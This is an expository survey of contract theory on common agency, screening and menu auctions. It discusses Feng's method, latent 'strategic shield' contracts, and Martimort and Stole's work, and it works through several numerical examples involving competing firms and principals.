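- His preferences are weakly separable, so his ranking of one principal's contracts does not depend on what he gets from the others.
- All the principals except one offer a single contract, so only one menu involves a choice.

### Which equilibria the method recovers

Feng shows that when agents are never indifferent between different combinations of contracts, the method recovers an equilibrium in which no principal randomises if and only if each item on every menu is chosen by at least one type.

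To see why, take an equilibrium in which every item has a taker. The list of what each type takes from principal i is a direct mechanism that produces her whole menu. If another direct mechanism were better for her, she could offer its contracts as a menu. Without ties, each type would have to choose the contract that the mechanism assigns to it, so the principal would gain, which is impossible in equilibrium. Conversely, a menu built from a direct mechanism contains only items that the mechanism assigns to some type.

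The method therefore misses equilibria that depend on latent contracts, which Feng calls strategic shields. In the earlier example of trade without exclusive contracts, the method finds none of the equilibria in which both sellers trade, because a direct mechanism for a buyer of known type leaves out the two-unit package that nobody buys.

When the agent is never indifferent, only equilibria with shields can be better for the principals than the best ones the method finds. Feng has an example of such an improvement but expects the scope for them to be limited. In the two-seller game, however, the unused packages allow both sellers to earn as much as $6. (That game involves ties, so Feng's theorem does not cover it.)

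### Principals who care about each other's contracts

A lobby may care what a minister promises its opponent, and a retailer may care how much her competitor buys. The agent's indirect utility is then not enough to describe a principal's problem. Two combinations may be equally good for the agent but very different for the principal, so her payoff depends on which one he chooses.

Feng handles this case by assuming that the agent's choices are consistent. If the agent chooses a combination from large menus and it is still available when the menus shrink, he must choose it again. If he randomises, the probabilities of the surviving combinations must keep their proportions. For example, if he chose three combinations with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼ and one of the last two disappears, the remaining two must have probabilities ⅔ and ⅓. This is the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce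 proposed in 1959.

An agent who is never indifferent always satisfies the assumption. If he can be indifferent, the assumption rules out some punishments, such as the one in Pavan and Calzolari's example where the high type switched from l to r although his original choices were still available.

Under this assumption, and if the agent does not randomise, in every equilibrium where each principal offers one menu for certain, each principal has a smaller menu that is also a best response to her rivals' full menus. These smaller menus may not be best responses to each other, as in the A, B, C game when both principals offer only B.

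### A few regimes and a fine adjustment

Feng applies the method to a delegation problem without payments. Principal 1 chooses a number o₁, principal 2 chooses o₂, and the agent wants their sum to equal his type t. Each principal wants her number close to an ideal that depends on t. Every loss is the squared distance from the ideal.

Suppose a city manager wants t million dollars of funding, where t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The federal government wants to contribute nothing if t is below ½ and half a million otherwise. The state wants total funding of 1.2t million, so its ideal contribution is 1.2t million if t is below ½ and (1.2t − ½) million otherwise.

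In one equilibrium, the federal government offers the manager either nothing or $500,000, and the state lets him take any amount up to $500,000. A manager who wants $300,000 takes it all from the state, while one who wants $800,000 takes $500,000 from the federal government and $300,000 from the state. The manager always gets the total he wants, and the federal government contributes its ideal amount.

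The state gives less than it would like. If it removed a range of amounts from its menu, some managers would move up to the top of the range, but others would move down to the bottom. Under Feng's conditions, no such restriction helps the state. In this example, the conditions hold as long as the state wants no more than 25 per cent extra.

Feng compares the result to franchising, where a franchisor offers a few store formats and local owners adjust the details. But the theorem assumes that principal 1 has the same ideal for every type within a segment. The federal government offers two amounts because those are the only two it wants to give, so the example does not explain why a principal with finer preferences would offer a coarse menu.

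In a second application, two firms sell bundles of goods to a consumer who must deal with both or neither. Suppose the goods are a phone and a service plan, production is free, and the pair is worth between $300 and $500 to the consumer, with every value equally likely. Buying the same good twice is wasteful. In the equilibria that the method finds, each firm charges about $167. The method does not determine who sells what. One firm may sell the phone and the other the plan, or both may offer either good at that price. Together the firms charge about $333, so there is a one-in-six chance that the consumer buys nothing, whereas a single firm selling both goods would charge $300 and always make the sale.

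### One imaginary principal

Feng's method constructs some equilibria in many settings, whereas David Martimort, Aggey Semenov and Lars Stole, in a 2018 paper, find every equilibrium allocation in one standard screening model, in which buyers differ in how much they value quality. According to Feng, they characterise the allocations through "self-generating optimization programs". An allocation is self-generating if it solves an optimisation problem that it helps to define. This is also a fixed point, but it concerns what each type gets rather than the menus and the agent's strategy.

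Martimort and Stole (2025), in *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information*, use a related approach for principals who all want to influence the same action. They add a private type to Bernheim and Whinston's menu auctions. Each principal offers a schedule of non-negative payments, one for each action, and the agent may accept any of the schedules. He cares only about the total payment, so the principals' separate problems can be added together. In equilibrium, the agent's action also solves the problem of a single "surrogate" principal.

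Suppose two principals each value a unit of a public good at $2. Supplying q units costs the agent θq + ½q², where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. To get one more unit from type θ, a principal must also leave a larger surplus to lower-cost types, who could imitate him. Here the extra surplus costs her θ per unit, so she pays 2 − θ for the last unit. The agent supplies the good until his marginal cost, θ + q, equals the principals' combined payment for one more unit, 2(2 − θ), so q = 4 − 3θ.

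| | Quantity | Quantity when θ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient amount | 4 − θ | 3.5 |
| The two principals act as one | 4 − 2θ | 3 |
| They act separately | 4 − 3θ | 2.5 |

Principals acting together would deduct the cost of the agent's surplus once, but when they act separately, each deducts it in full and ignores the effect on the other. The quantity therefore depends on how the benefits are divided between them. If one principal valued a unit at $4 and the other at nothing, only the first would pay, and the quantity would rise to 4 − 2θ. By contrast, when everyone knows the agent's costs, the efficient quantity depends only on the sum of the principals' values.

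Most earlier papers on common agency with private information assumed that payment schedules were smooth. A jump in one principal's schedule creates a jump in the others' problems, and textbook methods of optimal control then fail. Martimort and Stole use methods designed for problems with jumps to study the cases this assumption excluded.

They find that all the equilibria they study involve the same deduction for the agent's surplus and differ only in the set of actions available to the surrogate principal. When this set is unrestricted, the solution is the smooth equilibrium that earlier papers had selected. In other equilibria, the set has gaps. The principals pay nothing for actions in a gap, so a principal who wanted one of these actions would have to compensate the agent without help from the others. Agent types that would have chosen these actions bunch together outside the gap. The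 agent is better off in the smooth equilibrium than in those with gaps.

The earlier conclusions about distortions thus hold even without smooth schedules, although the prediction of a single outcome depends on them. Martimort and Stole give conditions under which particular gaps can arise in equilibrium, but many equilibria remain.

### When competing firms post a single price

*Screening Under Competition* identifies markets in which a firm's best menu is simple whatever its rivals offer. A consumer wants one unit of a good and may buy from only one firm. Her values for the firms' versions are independent of each other. If f is the density of her values for one firm's version, the main condition is

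2f(θ) + θf′(θ) > 0 for every value θ.

This condition holds exactly when the revenue a monopolist would earn from a single price is a strictly concave function of that price. When it holds, every best response by the firm has the same outcome as offering the whole unit at one price, even if its rivals offer complicated menus. If it holds for every firm, an equilibrium in single prices exists.

The condition can fail when consumers form separate groups. In an example from the paper, with values multiplied by ten, firm 1's good is equally likely to be worth $3 or $7 to the consumer. Firm 2's good is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10, and firm 2 charges $4. Firm 1's best single price is $3. The low-value consumer then buys from it 40 per cent of the time and the high-value consumer 80 per cent, so its expected revenue is $1.80. Suppose firm 1 instead offers three-quarters of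 a unit for $2.25 and a whole unit for $4. The low-value consumer takes the first package 40 per cent of the time and the high-value consumer takes the second 70 per cent of the time, which raises firm 1's expected revenue to $1.85.

### Can an economist delete contracts that nobody chooses?

The same paper studies two firms whose customers may buy from both, up to one unit in total. Each firm offers a finite menu. The paper argues that contracts nobody chooses do not affect revenue, so an economist looking for equilibria can delete them.

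Deleting them leaves revenue unchanged as long as both firms keep their current menus, but it can change what a firm would earn from a different menu.

The example with two groups of consumers shows how. Suppose firm 1 charges $3 for a whole unit, and firm 2 offers a quarter of a unit for $1 as well as a whole unit for $4. Nobody has a reason to buy the quarter, because a consumer who values a unit of firm 2's good at more than $4 prefers the whole unit, and one who values it at less prefers to buy none, so firm 1 still expects to earn $1.80.

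If firm 1 switches to its two packages, firm 2's quarter unit starts to sell. A consumer who values firm 1's good at $7 and firm 2's at between $4 and $8 now buys three-quarters of a unit from firm 1 and a quarter from firm 2. Firm 1 gets $2.25 from her instead of its $4 price for a whole unit. Its expected revenue from the two packages falls from $1.85 to $1.70, which is less than the $1.80 it gets from its single price.

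If the firms can sell only in quarters, unused packages can even sustain an equilibrium. Suppose firm 2 offers one, two, three or four quarters for $1, $2, $3 or $4. The consumer can then complete any partial purchase from firm 1 at the same rate, so the most she will pay firm 1 is proportional to the quantity. When values are proportional to quantity, a single price is always optimal for a seller, and firm 1's best price is $3. Firm 2 cannot do better either, because no menu earns it more than the $1.60 it expects from charging $4 for a whole unit. Deleting firm 2's three smaller packages, which nobody buys, would let firm 1 again earn $1.85 by changing its menu, and the equilibrium would disappear.

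When firms can sell any fraction of a unit, as in the paper, no finite number of unused packages can stop firm 1 from gaining a little in this example. Firm 1 can offer slightly less than a whole unit, which leaves a gap too small for any of firm 2's packages to fill. Firm 2 could prevent this by offering every quantity at $4 per unit, but that menu would be infinite.

The deletion is harmless in the paper's main model, where the consumer buys from only one firm. Some consumers place almost no value on firm 1's good, so any package that could attract customers from the rest of firm 2's menu already has buyers. When consumers can split their purchases, two of the paper's results hold without the deletion. In every equilibrium, each consumer's purchases from the two firms add up to one unit, and each firm sells a whole unit to some consumers. The proofs show that a firm would gain by adding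 a contract to its existing menu, without removing anything from either menu.
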